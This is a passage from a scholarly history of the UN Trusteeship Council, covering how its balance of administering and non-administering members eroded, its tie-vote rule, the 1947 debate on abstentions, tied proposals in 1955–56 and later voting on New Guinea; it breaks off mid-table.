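Some doubted that a share in Nauru was enough to make New Zealand and the United Kingdom administering states, because the Nauru agreement gave Australia alone the power to legislate for the island and run it. In the Assembly debate of December 1959, India's delegate argued that New Zealand would be only a "sleeping partner" there once Western Samoa became independent, and could be regarded as no longer an administering state. By the same reasoning, the United Kingdom would have counted as non-administering after Tanganyika's independence. From July 1962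 only Australia and the United States would have counted as administering members, against four non-administering permanent members, and equality would have ended more than five years earlier than it did.

*The Composition of the Trusteeship Council* took the argument seriously and suggested that the problem might have gone unnoticed since the early 1960s. In November 1967 the British delegate unintentionally gave the argument some support by telling the Council that the three governments had agreed to leave the actual administration of Nauru to Australia. But Bailey had taken the opposite view, and the UN's practice was consistent with his.

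When Nauru became independent on 31 January 1968, the Council permanently lost its equal balance of administering and non-administering members. New Zealand left the Council, and the United Kingdom stayed as a non-administering member, as France had done. The only remaining administering members were Australia, which still administered New Guinea, and the United States, which administered the Pacific Islands. The non-administering members were China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and, until its term ended in December, Liberia.

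The Council had asked the Secretary-General for a legal study of its future composition on 22 November 1967, and it had one the next day. The study concluded that Liberia should finish its term and that the Council should then consist only of the members with automatic seats, until the last trusteeship agreement ended. It gave several reasons:

- The purpose of equality was to allow adequate outside supervision of the administering states, and a permanent majority of non-administering members would serve that purpose equally well.
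- The Charter had never required equal numbers in the Fourth Committee or the Assembly, under whose authority the Council worked.
- The Council had already operated with a non-administering majority in 1960, 1961 and 1962.
- No amendment could restore equality while all five permanent members kept their seats.

The last of these is arithmetically correct, because two administering states can never balance the permanent members without territories. The first is more doubtful as an account of Article 86, because it assumes that equal seats protected only one side, when they had also protected the administering states from being outvoted. The study allowed for this by adding that those states could raise the matter if they thought the change would harm them.

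The study also used precedent selectively. The Secretary-General's note had described the Council of 1960 as out of line with Article 86, and the Assembly had tolerated the imbalance in 1961 as a stopgap, despite three formal reservations. The gaps of 1960 to 1962 therefore support little beyond Meron's point about temporary inequality. Toussaint makes the better legal argument for the Council of 1968. Once Liberia's term ended, the Council had no surplus elected members, and the administering states were outnumbered before anyone was elected, so the clause on elections had no effect. The study came close to this argument when it said that the sub-paragraph would become inoperative.

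### The change in the Soviet position

In the debate of December 1959, the Soviet delegate objected to an unequal Council, even though the surplus would have been of non-administering states, the Soviet Union's own side. The delegate said that the Assembly would have to hold a special session on 27 April 1960, the day French administration of Togoland ended. In April 1961 Lapin, speaking for the Soviet Union, did not object to leaving the unequal Council as it was. By November 1967 the Soviet delegate, Shakhov, was arguing that a smaller, unequal Council was compatible with the Charter, because the equality rule existed to stop the administering states from outnumbering the others.

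*The Composition of the Trusteeship Council* suggests, perhaps with some irony, that the Soviet Union must have reconsidered the legal merits, since it could not have overlooked the issue. It also points to the Soviet Union's general opposition to amending the Charter. If equality had been compulsory in 1967, an amendment would have been the obvious next step, and any amendment to Article 86 might have reopened debate over the permanent members' guaranteed seats.

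All three positions also show a preference for the General Assembly. The special session proposed in 1959 would have put the question of the Council's membership to the Assembly. In 1961 Lapin wanted the Assembly, not the Council, to decide how to wind up the trusteeship system. In a speech recorded in the UN Trusteeship Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Thirteen Hundred and Twenty-Fourth Meeting* (1967), Shakhov left the remaining colonial questions to the Assembly and its decolonisation committee, the Committee of Twenty-Four. A government that expected little from the Council had less reason to care about its exact composition, although this is an inference from the speeches and not something the delegates said.

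### Why nobody amended the Charter

Under Article 108, an amendment to the Charter takes effect only if all five permanent members ratify it. Soviet opposition was therefore a serious but not necessarily decisive obstacle. In 1963 the Assembly had voted to enlarge the Security Council with the support of only one permanent member, China, and to enlarge the Economic and Social Council with the support of none, yet all five had ratified both changes by 1965. The 1969 article on the Trusteeship Council's composition attributes this to the moral pressure of an Assembly vote, which it says permanent members find hard to resist unless their immediate interests are at stake.

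Restoring equality would have required removing the automatic seats of permanent members without territories, as Egypt had proposed in 1945. Equality would then have been possible with any number of administering states, apart from gaps in the middle of a term. In 1968, for example, the Council could have had Australia, the United States and two elected members. But China, France, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom would have had to ratify the loss of their own guaranteed seats.

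When the Council considered the Secretary-General's study on 23 November 1967, the Soviet representative, Shakhov, was the only member to comment. After January 1968, only New Guinea and the Pacific Islands would remain under supervision. Australia and the United States had the most to gain from equality, but neither took up the suggestion that administering states might raise the matter. The Council took note of the study and the Soviet remarks and closed the session.

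Australia was entitled to a seat only because it administered New Guinea, so its entitlement ended when Papua New Guinea became independent in 1975. The United States was then the only administering member, until Palau's independence in 1994 made it a non-administering member. In the 1959 debate, Guinea's delegate had said that nobody could conceive of a Trusteeship Council without trust territories, and most lawyers expected the Council to disappear with the last of them. It still exists, and its only members are the five permanent members of the Security Council. According to the United Nations' *Trusteeship Council Elects President, Vice-President of Sixty-ninth Session, Adopts Provisional Agenda*, they met briefly in 2013 and chose a French president and a British vice-president by acclamation.

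## Tied votes and what happened to the proposals

Article 89 of the Charter gives each member of the Trusteeship Council one vote and requires decisions to be made by a majority of the members present and voting. It has no special procedure for ties, which occurred whenever every member voted and the administering and non-administering states voted as opposing blocs. The Council added a tie procedure to its own rules in the spring of 1947.

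### The voting rule

The UN Trusteeship Council's *Rules of Procedure for the Trusteeship Council* (1947), which the members approved on 23 April of that year, set out the procedure:

- Each member cast one vote by show of hands, or by roll call if any member had asked for one beforehand.
- Only votes for and against counted. A member who abstained did not count as voting.
- A proposal passed if it had more votes for it than against it.
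- If the numbers were equal, the Council voted again at its next meeting, or after a brief recess if the members preferred.
- The proposal failed unless the second vote produced a majority in favour.

The last two steps come from rule 38, which did not apply to elections. If two candidates for a single post tied on the second ballot, the President of the Council drew lots between them.

The President had no casting vote. He was one of the members' representatives and had the same vote as the others, which he could pass to an alternate or adviser while he chaired the meeting. Both sides held the chair at different times. Rafik Asha of Syria, a non-administering member, presided as the 1956 summer session opened, according to the UN Trusteeship Council's *Trusteeship Council Eighteenth Session Official Records*. A casting vote would have upset the balance of seats, because the President's side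 could have won every evenly split vote during his term. Tied elections for President were decided by drawing lots, so in an evenly divided Council, chance might have determined which side had that advantage.

The Secretariat's draft of rule 38 allowed the second vote only at the next meeting. The American delegate, Gerig, pointed out that on the last day of a session the next meeting might be six months away. He proposed also allowing the vote after a brief recess, during which members could consult one another, and he proposed the exception for elections. Nobody objected to either change, according to the record for 8 April, the UN Trusteeship Council's *Eleventh Meeting* (1947). The Council's *Rules of Procedure of the Trusteeship Council* (1952) kept the same wording on majorities, abstentions and ties.

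### The argument over abstentions

The delegates had spent much longer that afternoon on the rule about majorities. The Secretariat wanted to add a sentence saying that members who abstained or cast invalid votes would not count as voting. Because the Soviet Union had left its seat empty, nine delegates were present, five of them from administering states.

Mexico's delegate, Padilla Nervo, objected that the rule would let very few members decide for the whole Council. He argued that a member who took part in a debate and then abstained was not in the same position as one who had stayed away. If three of the nine members present abstained, four votes would carry a decision, whereas five would be needed if the abstainers counted. He thought this especially important in a Council that was supposed to have equal sides, and said that the Soviet absence had already given the administering powers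 a permanent majority. He later took the example to what he called the point of absurdity, with seven members abstaining and two of the remaining three deciding for a Council of ten.

Padilla Nervo suggested that important decisions should require a majority of all the Council's members, which meant six of the ten. He also mentioned requiring a two-thirds majority for certain decisions, or setting a quorum (a minimum attendance). A quorum would not have solved the problem in his example, because all ten members were present.

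Sir Carl Berendsen of New Zealand thought it preposterous to count a deliberate abstention as a vote. He recalled a General Assembly committee whose chairman had declared a proposal lost with roughly 20 votes for, 10 against and 11 abstentions. After three days of argument, the committee overruled the chairman by 44 votes to 4.

Belgium's delegate, Ryckmans, replied that Article 89 of the Charter covered all the Council's decisions, so the Council had no power to require a two-thirds majority for some of them. He then argued that a legal text should be read so that its words have some effect. If abstainers counted as voting, "present and voting" would mean the same as "present", and the words "and voting" would add nothing. He also asked what he would be doing if the President called for votes in favour, votes against and abstentions, and he raised his hand for none of them. Anyone who wanted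 to count declared abstentions, he said, would have to recognise a fourth option, which was to "disappear under the table".

Ryckmans made the stronger legal argument. His reading also rules out the six-vote requirement, because Article 89 requires a majority of those who vote, not of the full membership. But he did not answer the practical objection that a few members could bind the rest. The Charter allowed that, and only the members could prevent it, by attending and voting.

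Australia and France opposed the extra sentence for a different reason. The Australian delegate, Makin, said that the Assembly was the parent body and that the Council should follow its precedents instead of writing a rule that might conflict with them. China's delegate, Liu Chieh, agreed with the Secretariat about abstentions but not about invalid votes, arguing that a member who filled in a ballot wrongly had intended to vote. Thomas, the British delegate, replied that trying to vote was not the same as voting, just as trying to get up in the morning was not the same as getting up.

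The President, F. B. Sayre of the United States, then took two votes by show of hands, which were meant only to guide the committee drafting the final rules. The delegates voted 5–3 to leave abstentions out of the count. They split 4–4 on whether to leave out invalid votes, and Sayre presumed that the drafters would therefore not add wording to exclude them. In line with these votes, the final rules exclude abstainers and do not mention invalid votes.

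The record does not show how each delegate voted, but Australia, France and Mexico had spoken against the sentence, which matches the three votes against it. If those were the three, Australia and France, both administering states, voted with Mexico, the Council's most outspoken critic of the rule. The 5–3 vote therefore probably did not divide administering from non-administering states, even though Padilla Nervo had presented the issue as one that affected the balance between them.

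### Why abstentions mattered when the sides were equal

The effect of the rule is easier to see with a little algebra. Suppose each side has *n* members, one side supports a proposal and the other opposes it. If *a* of the supporters and *b* of the opponents abstain, the vote is *n* − *a* in favour and *n* − *b* against. Then:

- if *b* is greater than *a*, the proposal passes
- if *a* and *b* are equal, it ties
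- if *a* is greater than *b*, it fails

When the Council is evenly split, a proposal passes if one opponent abstains and all its supporters vote for it. If one member on each side abstains, the vote remains tied. Absence has the same effect as abstention because the rule counts only members who are present and voting. A member who switches sides also breaks the tie, but changes the margin by two votes instead of one.

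Padilla Nervo's requirement would have changed this. A majority of all 2*n* members is *n* + 1, so a side that voted together would still have needed one vote from the other side, however many of its opponents abstained. Under the rule that the Council adopted, a government could let a proposal through by abstaining, which is much easier for a delegate than voting in favour when the proposal criticises an ally.

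In April 1947 the choice of voting rule also favoured the administering states. The five of them could outvote the four other members present, but a six-vote requirement would have forced them to find another vote. Once all the seats were filled, the rule no longer favoured either side, at least on paper, because each side could benefit if a member of the other abstained.

### How many proposals failed on ties

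*Article 89*, a United Nations survey of the Council's voting in the mid-1950s, describes tied votes as "by no means uncommon" and attributes them to the equal membership. It counts 49 proposals that failed because the Council tied twice in succession. Of these, 15 failed at the fifteenth session and 17 at the sixteenth, both in 1955. Another 7 failed at the seventeenth, early in 1956, and 10 at the eighteenth, which ran from 7 June to 14 August 1956, according to the United Nations index of the Council's proceedings.

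The Council tied on three other proposals, all draft resolutions on petitions. It broke each tie on a second vote, adopting two and rejecting one.

Fifty-two proposals therefore went to a second vote, and two of them were adopted. The third tie to be broken produced a majority against the proposal, which would also have failed on another tie. A second vote could help if a member had missed the first one, or if the recess gave delegates time to obtain new instructions or persuade somebody. But the delegates spoke for governments, and a government that had opposed a proposal before the recess presumably still opposed it afterward. When members reached a compromise, they may have put it into a new text, which would count as a separate proposal. The number of broken ties could therefore understate how often a tie led to some agreement.

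The number of proposals that failed on ties fell by almost half, from 32 in 1955 to 17 in 1956. The Council grew from twelve members to fourteen over the same period, but the two sides remained equal, so the growth alone is unlikely to explain the fall. The survey does not give the total number of votes, so the share that ended in ties is unknown. Members may have agreed more often, but it is equally possible that the Council had fewer petitions to deal with or that members asked for fewer separate votes. No similar count has been found for the sessions before 1955 or after August 1956, so it is hard to know whether 32 was normal for a year.

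### What the 49 proposals were about

The survey sorted the proposals by subject but gave exact numbers for only three of its groups, which together account for 18. It put a majority of the 49, so at least 25, in the largest group, and the remainder concerned a French draft resolution on the future of French Togoland. Subtraction gives the possible range for each of these two groups:

| Subject | Proposals that failed on two ties |
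|---|---|
| Parts of draft resolutions on petitions, or of drafting committees' recommendations on conditions in the territories | 25 to 30 |
| Whether to apply the usual petition procedure to particular documents | 8 |
| General Assembly recommendations that the Council take some action | 7 |
| Requests for oral hearings | 3 |
| The French draft resolution on French Togoland | 1 to 6 |
| Total | 49 |

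Most of the ties therefore arose from the work of the Standing Committee on Petitions and the committees that drafted the Council's conclusions on each territory. The eight proposals in the second row also came from the petitions committee's reports, but they concerned how to handle a document, not what to reply.

The three ties over oral hearings probably include the summer 1955 vote in which the Council split six to six on whether to hear a petitioner from the French Cameroons. A tie was a complete defeat for a petitioner, because a hearing can't be granted in part.

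### Votes on single sentences

Most of the other ties had smaller effects. According to the United Nations survey, the failed proposals were usually parts of other proposals that the Council adopted, or alternatives to them. A resolution might pass without one of its paragraphs, or one version of a recommendation might fail and another pass.

This was possible because the Council could vote on a text piece by piece. The UN Trusteeship Council record of a later meeting, at the thirty-second session, gives a simple example, although it did not involve a tie. The American delegate, Dickinson, asked for a separate vote on the last sentence of a three-sentence paragraph of recommendations. The Council adopted the first two sentences by 7 votes to none, with 1 abstention, and the last by 6 votes to none, with 2 abstentions. It then adopted the whole paragraph. Dickinson explained that he had abstained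 on the last sentence because it went further than the visiting mission had. The mission had wanted Australia only to look into getting help from UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency.

Because the two sides had equal votes, this procedure gave each a good way to remove a sentence it disliked. Dickinson's request for a separate vote meant that the sentence needed a majority to stay in, so two tied votes would have removed it. A proposal to delete the sentence would itself have needed a majority, so a tie would have kept the sentence in. A delegation that could count on exactly half the votes was therefore better off asking for a separate vote than moving an amendment to delete the sentence.

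Delegates could disagree over a single word. In August 1956, during the discussion of Nauru, one delegate objected to "only" in a sentence about training and appointing indigenous people to positions of responsibility. According to the United Nations record of the meeting, he said that the sentence was supposed to be factual and that the word implied a criticism.

Several of the 49 failed proposals could have come from a single resolution if members voted on its paragraphs separately, and a failed paragraph might have contained the most important recommendation in a text or a minor qualification. The figure is therefore good evidence that the two sides often disagreed about wording, but not that the Council failed to act on 49 occasions.

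### The petition that got no decision

The survey describes two cases in which tied votes, or the risk of them, caused further difficulty. The first was at the sixteenth session, in the summer of 1955. The Standing Committee on Petitions had sent the Council two alternative versions of a draft resolution on one petition. The committee also had equal numbers from the two sides, which may be why it could not settle on one version. The Council tied twice and rejected both versions.

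That left the Council with no proposal on the petition. Under rule 38 a proposal failed, but its subject stayed open, so the members could return to it with a different text. They sent the petition back to the committee. At the seventeenth session, early the next year, the committee recommended a new draft and the Council adopted it.

If the same members were on opposite sides in the two votes, each half of the Council would rather leave the petitioner without an answer for the time being than accept the other half's version. The petitioner got a resolution after a delay of at least several months. The equal split in the committee had helped cause the problem, but the committee also solved it, which suggests that some of its members were willing to change their positions once both of the first versions had failed.

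### The three texts on Nauru

The second case was more serious because it concerned one of the main aims of the trusteeship system. On 8 August 1956, the date given in the UN Trusteeship Council's *Trusteeship Council 18th session official records 740th meeting* (1956), the members considered three alternative conclusions about Nauru's progress towards self-government or independence and adopted none of them. The survey attributes this to "tie votes or ... other reasons", so at least one may have failed outright.

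The next morning the Guatemalan delegate, Arenales Catalán, who had sponsored one of the three texts, proposed that the Council tell the General Assembly that all three had failed and print them in its report. India's delegate, Jaipal, said that the introductory paragraphs on the subject would probably pass but would lose most of their value without recommendations from the Council, according to the UN Trusteeship Council's *741st Meeting* (1956).

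Other delegations accepted the first half of the Guatemalan proposal, which was to report that the Council had failed to agree, but they objected to including texts that it had not adopted. The objection is understandable, since an official report would then present proposals that had failed to win a majority alongside conclusions that had won one. Without those texts, however, the Assembly would not know what the members had disagreed about.

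At the next meeting, the Council voted to include the texts by 7 votes to 6, with 1 abstention. If the abstaining member had voted against, the vote would have tied 7–7, and a second tie would have kept the texts out. They would also have stayed out under the requirement Padilla Nervo had suggested in 1947, because seven votes are not a majority of the Council's fourteen members. In this case, the low threshold that worried him gave the Assembly more information about a divided Council.

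The Council, however, made no recommendation on self-government for Nauru that year. Seven votes were enough to publish the three texts in its report to the Assembly, but only as the views of various members on what Australia, which ran the island, should do.

On 10 August, two days after the three texts failed, the members unanimously adopted another text, according to *Non-Self-Governing Territories and the Trusteeship System*, the chapter on trusteeship in the UN yearbook for 1956.

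### Which side a tie favoured

A tied vote defeated the proposal, so it favoured the side that did not need one adopted. On most questions about conditions in a territory, that side was the administering state, whose government carried on as before if a criticism failed. The effect could last into the following year, because the government did not have to account for its response to a recommendation the Council had never adopted.

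Non-administering members could also use ties to block proposals that an administering state wanted, such as a favourable conclusion about its policies. But a blocked favourable conclusion usually mattered less to a government than a blocked criticism did to its critics, because the government lost only a sentence in a report and kept all of its powers. A tie mattered more to an administering state when it wanted the Council to act on a territory's future, as France did with its draft resolution on French Togoland, because it then needed a majority.

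On seven of the 49 proposals, a tie also let half of the Council block action on a request from the Assembly. The tie benefited whichever members disliked the request. Who benefited also varied in the eight disputes over documents, where a tie could keep a document in or out of the usual procedure depending on how the proposal was worded.

The survey does not list the sponsors of the 49 proposals or quote their texts, so it can't show how many of the failed proposals criticized an administering state and how many expressed approval of one. The view that ties mostly helped administering states is inferred from the Council's limited powers and the subjects of the proposals.

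A count of failed proposals would miss part of the effect of equal seats, because delegates knew before they voted that the two sides had equal votes. A member who wanted to criticise or praise a government could see that a strong text was likely to tie, while a milder one might persuade somebody on the other side to abstain. Some sponsors must have softened their proposals for this reason, or never submitted them. Those proposals are not among the 49, and some of the softened ones would have passed and been recorded as agreements.

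## How members voted inside the Council

The 49 proposals that failed on ties in 1955 and 1956 show that the Council often divided evenly. They are weaker evidence that it divided between administering and non-administering states, because members on both sides could cross over and still produce a tie. The Council's records give only totals for votes by show of hands, and list each government's vote only for roll calls.

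Scholars at the time did little to fill this gap. Harold K. Jacobson observed in his encyclopedia article *Trusteeship* that most research on the system was historical or legal, partly because such work was technically easier. The statistical studies of voting that he cited in *The United Nations and Colonialism* (1962) dealt with the General Assembly. The best evidence for the Council comes from a few disputes in which the vote totals, the membership list and the delegates' speeches together narrow down who voted which way.

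### The empty Soviet seat

In December 1946 the Soviet Union asked the Assembly to reject the first eight trusteeship agreements as contrary to the Charter. Article 79 required "the states directly concerned" to agree the terms of each trusteeship, but the Charter did not define the phrase and the Assembly had never settled which states it covered. The Soviet Union wanted the governments that had written the drafts to submit new ones. Its proposal lost by 34 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. The Assembly then approved each agreement with 41 votes in favour.

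China, Iraq, Mexico and the United States, four of the five non-administering members of the first Council, were among the 41 states that had approved the trusteeship agreements. The fifth, the Soviet Union, considered the agreements unlawful. It refused to take part in the Council because, in its view, no state was yet administering a trust territory, so the Council had no valid membership.

The Council first met on 26 March 1947. In his opening speech, UN Secretary-General Trygve Lie admitted that the agreements had not fully satisfied every member. He added that the administering states may sometimes have wondered whether they or the territories needed the UN's protection more. He also welcomed a Council of five administering and five non-administering members, but the UN Trusteeship Council's *First Session Official Records* (1947) list only nine delegations as present.

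Two weeks later Padilla Nervo of Mexico complained that the administering powers were "always in the majority". With all ten members present, any text that one side opposed as a bloc would have tied 5–5 and failed. With nine, the administering states could pass a text that all the others opposed. A criticism of an administering state failed by 5 votes to 4, but it would have failed with ten members too, because the non-administering states had never had enough votes to pass a text on their own.

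The five administering states had a majority only if they all voted together. One abstention would have made the vote 4–4, and one defection would have put them in the minority. They were not voting as a bloc that spring, at least on procedure. In the straw vote on abstentions at the same meeting, Australia and France probably voted with Mexico. The non-administering side was not stable either, because the United States was about to leave it. The Security Council had approved the American agreement for the Pacific Islands on 2 April, six days before Padilla Nervo spoke.

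The Soviet Union took its seat in 1948. Its reasons are uncertain, but Dallin (1959) argued in *The Soviet View of the United Nations* that it stayed in the UN, despite serious misgivings, because it judged membership to be better than absence. He also warned that outsiders had no direct knowledge of how Soviet leaders made such decisions. The same reasoning would make sense for the Council, where an empty seat could only help the colonial powers.

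The Soviet Union did not take up every role open to it. In July 1949, when members were discussing who should go on the next mission to the Pacific territories, someone raised the possibility of a Soviet member. According to Jacobson's article, the Soviet delegate replied at once that his government would be unable to take part. Jacobson described this as the only time the question formally came up.

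The second long absence began in January 1950, when the Soviet Union started boycotting UN bodies that seated the Nationalist Chinese government on Taiwan instead of the People's Republic. It did not return until August. The Council had six administering and six non-administering members at the time, so the boycott gave the administering states a 6–5 majority when everyone else attended. This helped the colonial powers, even though the Soviet Union was their most persistent critic. The protest had little to do with trust territories, and the Soviet Union was making it throughout the UN.

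### The votes on China's credentials

After 1950 the Soviet Union argued about China's seat while attending Council meetings. In the later 1950s, when the Council had seven administering and seven non-administering members, it repeatedly refused Soviet requests for a separate vote on China's credentials, usually by 10 votes to 4. At least three non-administering members must have voted against the Soviet request each time the count was 10 to 4.

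China was almost certainly one of the non-administering states that voted against the request, since it had no reason to want a separate vote on its own credentials. At least two of the five elected members must also have voted against it. If all seven administering states did too, as seems likely, the elected members split three to two in favour of the Soviet request. The three were probably Burma, India and Syria (whose seat later passed to the United Arab Republic), which recognised the People's Republic. The other two would then have been Guatemala (later replaced by Paraguay) and Haiti. Britain also recognised the People's Republic, but usually voted in the UN to postpone the question of China's representation.

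After each refusal to hold a separate vote on China, the Council voted on the Secretary-General's report on credentials as a whole, and no member ever voted against it. At the twenty-third session, the Council approved the report by 13 votes to none, with one abstention, according to the United Nations survey of the period. At least three of the four members who had requested or supported a separate vote must therefore have voted for a report that accepted China's credentials.

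The argument lasted longer at the twenty-fourth session, in 1959. When the Council refused a separate vote, the Soviet delegate proposed deleting the names of the Chinese representatives from the report. After a long procedural discussion, Italy moved that the amendment was inadmissible, and the motion passed by 10 votes to none. At a later meeting, the 1060th, the Soviet delegate argued that a permanent member with about a quarter of the world's population had no representative on the Council. On this view, the non-administering side always had one member fewer than the official count.

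These votes are good evidence that the non-administering members divided over the Cold War. They are much weaker evidence of how the same governments voted on schools or self-government in a trust territory, since a government could easily have opposed the Soviet Union over China and agreed with it about Nauru. In 1956, when the Council also had seven members on each side, seventeen proposals failed on ties. If every member voted and each tie split the administering members from the non-administering ones, then China, Guatemala and Haiti voted with the Soviet Union each time.

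Non-administering members also disagreed with each other about the territories. At the Council's fourth session, in early 1949, the Philippines and the Soviet Union made separate proposals on how to represent the indigenous population. One delegate thought the proposals were so different that they needed separate votes, since a member might dislike both and support the Philippine text only as the less bad option. According to the Council's record, China's delegate, Lin Mousheng, said that the question was harder than it looked and raised practical and theoretical difficulties. Because the non-administering states held only half the seats, such divisions made it harder for them to win votes.

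### How one vote decided the result

Consider the Council of February 1951. The administering members were Australia, Belgium, France, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the others were Argentina, China, the Dominican Republic, Iraq, the Soviet Union and Thailand. Suppose that Iraq proposes a resolution criticising Belgium's schools in Ruanda-Urundi. The example is invented, and so are the votes in the table:

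| How members depart from their sides | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody does | 6 | 6 | Fails on a tie |
| New Zealand abstains | 6 | 5 | Passes |
| New Zealand votes for it | 7 | 5 | Passes |
| China abstains | 5 | 6 | Fails |
| China and New Zealand both abstain | 5 | 5 | Fails on a tie |
| China votes against it and New Zealand votes for it | 6 | 6 | Fails on a tie |
| China and the Dominican Republic vote against it, New Zealand votes for it and the United States abstains | 5 | 6 | Fails |

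A tie is enough to defeat the resolution, so Belgium needs China's vote only if one of its partners does not vote with it. China's vote can make up for that loss, and if the Dominican Republic also votes with Belgium, Belgium can lose two partners and still defeat the resolution.

If Belgium instead wants the Council to praise its schools, the six administering states need one more vote, or an abstention on the other side, and China or the Dominican Republic can provide it. The swing members therefore came from the side opposed to the proposal. They were New Zealand and the United States when the Council considered a criticism, and China and the Latin American states when it considered a text that an administering state wanted.

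This made the Assembly's elections important. The Assembly had chosen four of the six non-administering members of 1951, all except China and the Soviet Union. Jacobson wrote in *Trusteeship* that states with anticolonial views had been a majority in the Assembly since its first session, so in principle they could have sought a reliable critic for every elected seat. But a candidate needed two-thirds of the votes, and governments also considered other things, such as a region's claim to a seat.

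In a Council of twelve, one elected member who regularly sided with the six administering states gave them a working majority. The contest between Costa Rica and Norway for the last elected seat in November 1947 could therefore have mattered a great deal. Norway had no trust territory, but it was a Western European state with close ties to Britain, and might have been more willing than Costa Rica to vote with the administering states. This is a guess, since Norway did not win the seat and never served.

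Latin American members had ties to some of the colonial powers. In the notes to his 1962 article, Jacobson attributed several Assembly decisions partly to Latin American concern for Italy and sympathy for France, which later sat together on the Council as administering states. The same feelings may have influenced votes in the Council, though all his examples come from the Assembly.

The United States came under pressure from its allies over its position. Jacobson cites a report by Senator Wayne Morse, an American delegate to the Assembly in 1960, for several instances. An American abstention could be enough for the Council to pass a criticism of Belgium or France, so both had good reason to lobby for the American vote there too.

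### Ten amendments on New Guinea

By the summer of 1963 the Council was down to eight members. Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States were on the administering side, and China, France, Liberia and the Soviet Union on the other. The sides were equal, and on 25 June all eight attended a meeting on New Guinea, which Australia administered. The UN Trusteeship Council's *1223rd meeting* (1963) records 27 votes on the first sixteen paragraphs of the draft conclusions, including ten on amendments:

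| Amendment | Sponsor | For–against–abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take note of" Australia's decision to create a House of Assembly, instead of "commend" it | Liberia | 4–1–3 | Adopted |
| Attribute certain wishes to only "some of" the indigenous inhabitants | Liberia | 2–3–3 | Rejected |
| Describe the Administrator's Council as still purely advisory | Soviet Union | 2–4–2 | Rejected |
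| Refer to local government powers in general, not only the power to levy rates | Soviet Union | 3–0–4 | Adopted |
| "Key posts" instead of "senior posts" | Soviet Union | 4–0–3 | Adopted |
| "Further" administrative responsibilities | Australia | 5–1, abstentions not given | Adopted |
| Acknowledge that communications were a major problem | Liberia | Unanimous | Adopted |
| Urge Australia to revise its position on UN scholarships | Soviet Union | 2–5–1 | Rejected |
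| Confirm earlier recommendations | Soviet Union | 2–3–3 | Rejected |
| Replace a paragraph on target dates | United States | 4–2–2 | Adopted |

If the administering and non-administering members had each voted as a bloc, every disagreement between them would have ended in a 4–4 tie. None of the 27 votes tied, and in 19 of them nobody voted against. The four rejected amendments received only two votes each, so at least two of the four non-administering members did not support them. These amendments failed for lack of support among the non-administering members rather than because of the equal division of seats.

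Padilla Nervo had warned in 1947 that a few votes could commit the whole Council, and this also happened with the Soviet amendment on local government. It passed by three votes to none in a Council of eight, with four members abstaining. Padilla Nervo had expected a low threshold to help the administering powers, but here it helped the Soviet Union change a text about an Australian territory.

The Soviet delegate, Fotin, asked for roll calls on two sentences in the first paragraph. Both passed by 7 votes to none with one abstention. France abstained on the first, which apparently concerned the legislative powers that Australia had reserved to its own officials, while Australia voted in favour. Australia abstained on the second, and its three administering partners voted with the Soviet Union. Two roll calls on uncontroversial sentences are weak evidence of how governments usually voted, but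 they show that an administering state's closest allies did not always join it, even in an abstention.

The most serious disagreement was over the sixteenth paragraph, in which the drafting committee urged Australia to set target dates for New Guinea's advance. The United States proposed a milder text that called for "realistic plans and programmes" and left out the dates. Britain said it would vote for the American text, and Australia spoke in its favour. New Zealand's delegate, Corner, had served on the drafting committee and said he would not support any change. Liberia and the Soviet Union also opposed the American text.

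The American amendment nevertheless received four votes. If Corner kept his word, the administering side supplied only three of them, so the fourth must have come from China or France. If both had voted against it with Liberia and the Soviet Union, the amendment would have lost 4 to 3 and the target dates would have stayed in. New Zealand's refusal to follow the United States had given the non-administering states a chance to win, but they missed it because they were divided.

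The Soviet amendment to the same paragraph, which would have confirmed recommendations from the Council's twenty-seventh and twenty-ninth sessions, failed by 3 votes to 2. It would also have passed if China and France had both voted for it, by four votes to at most three.

Liberia's delegate, Angie Brooks, said afterwards that the American amendment had defeated years of effort by the Council and the UN's members. Fotin had already called it a step backward from the progress made when the Council's membership "had more faithfully reflected that of the General Assembly". The Council had five members elected by the Assembly at its twenty-seventh session, in 1961, but only one, Liberia, in 1963.

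## How the Fourth Committee got round a divided Council

Critics of the administering states had preferred the General Assembly to the Trusteeship Council long before Fotin compared the two in 1963. The administering states held half the seats on the Council, but in early 1957 they had only seven of the eighty votes in the Assembly and in its Fourth Committee, to which every UN member belonged. A delegation whose proposal failed in the Council could raise the subject again in the Committee, where it had a much better chance of winning.

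Winning a vote in the Committee settled little by itself, because the Assembly could only recommend how a government should run its territory. It often addressed its recommendations to the same Council that had failed to agree.

### From the Council's report to an Assembly resolution

A subject usually went through five stages:

1. The Council sent the Assembly an annual report, and sometimes a special report on one territory.
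2. The Fourth Committee debated the report and voted on draft resolutions. Every member had one vote, and a simple majority was enough.
3. The full Assembly, in plenary session, voted on the Committee's drafts. Article 18 of the UN Charter required a two-thirds majority of members present and voting on questions about the operation of the trusteeship system.
4. The Assembly addressed its resolution to the Council, to the administering states or to both.
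5. The Council decided by its own voting rule how to respond, and each government decided what to do in its territory.

A resolution on trusteeship needed a two-thirds majority in the plenary. Abstentions did not count, so it needed at least two votes in favour for every vote against.

On 15 November 1949, two paragraphs that the Committee had approved failed to win a two-thirds majority in the General Assembly. The United Nations' *Two Hundred and Fortieth Plenary Meeting* (1949) records that the Assembly's president, Carlos Romulo of the Philippines, applied the two-thirds rule to the operative parts of all the Committee's drafts. One paragraph, which held that every trust territory should have its seat of administration inside its own borders, received 29 votes to 15, with 8 abstentions, one short of the 30 it needed. The other, which called on the administering states to give the Council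 their plans for each territory's progress towards self-government or independence, fell further short, with 29 votes to 21 and 7 abstentions. The Assembly then adopted the rest of the resolution by 51 votes to none.

The paragraph on seats of administration mattered most to Australia, which governed New Guinea from Port Moresby, in its neighbouring colony of Papua. The Australian delegate, Hood, said that his government had chosen the town only after long study and that the Assembly should ask the Council to examine the question first. His procedural point was fair, but his proposal would also have moved the decision to a body in which Australia and the other administering states had half the votes.

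A request could win two-thirds of the votes in the Assembly's plenary and still fail on a tied vote in the Council. Of the 49 proposals that tied in the Council in 1955 and 1956, seven were Assembly requests.

### Unions with neighbouring colonies

The first long campaign concerned administrative unions between trust territories and neighbouring colonies. In resolution 224 (III) of November 1948, the Assembly asked the Council to study them. The Council had not finished a year later, so Guatemala and Cuba proposed a list of points for it to consider. The Committee approved their draft by 38 votes to 9, with 1 abstention. The plenary voted on each point separately:

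| Point for the Council to consider | For–against–abstaining |
|---|---|
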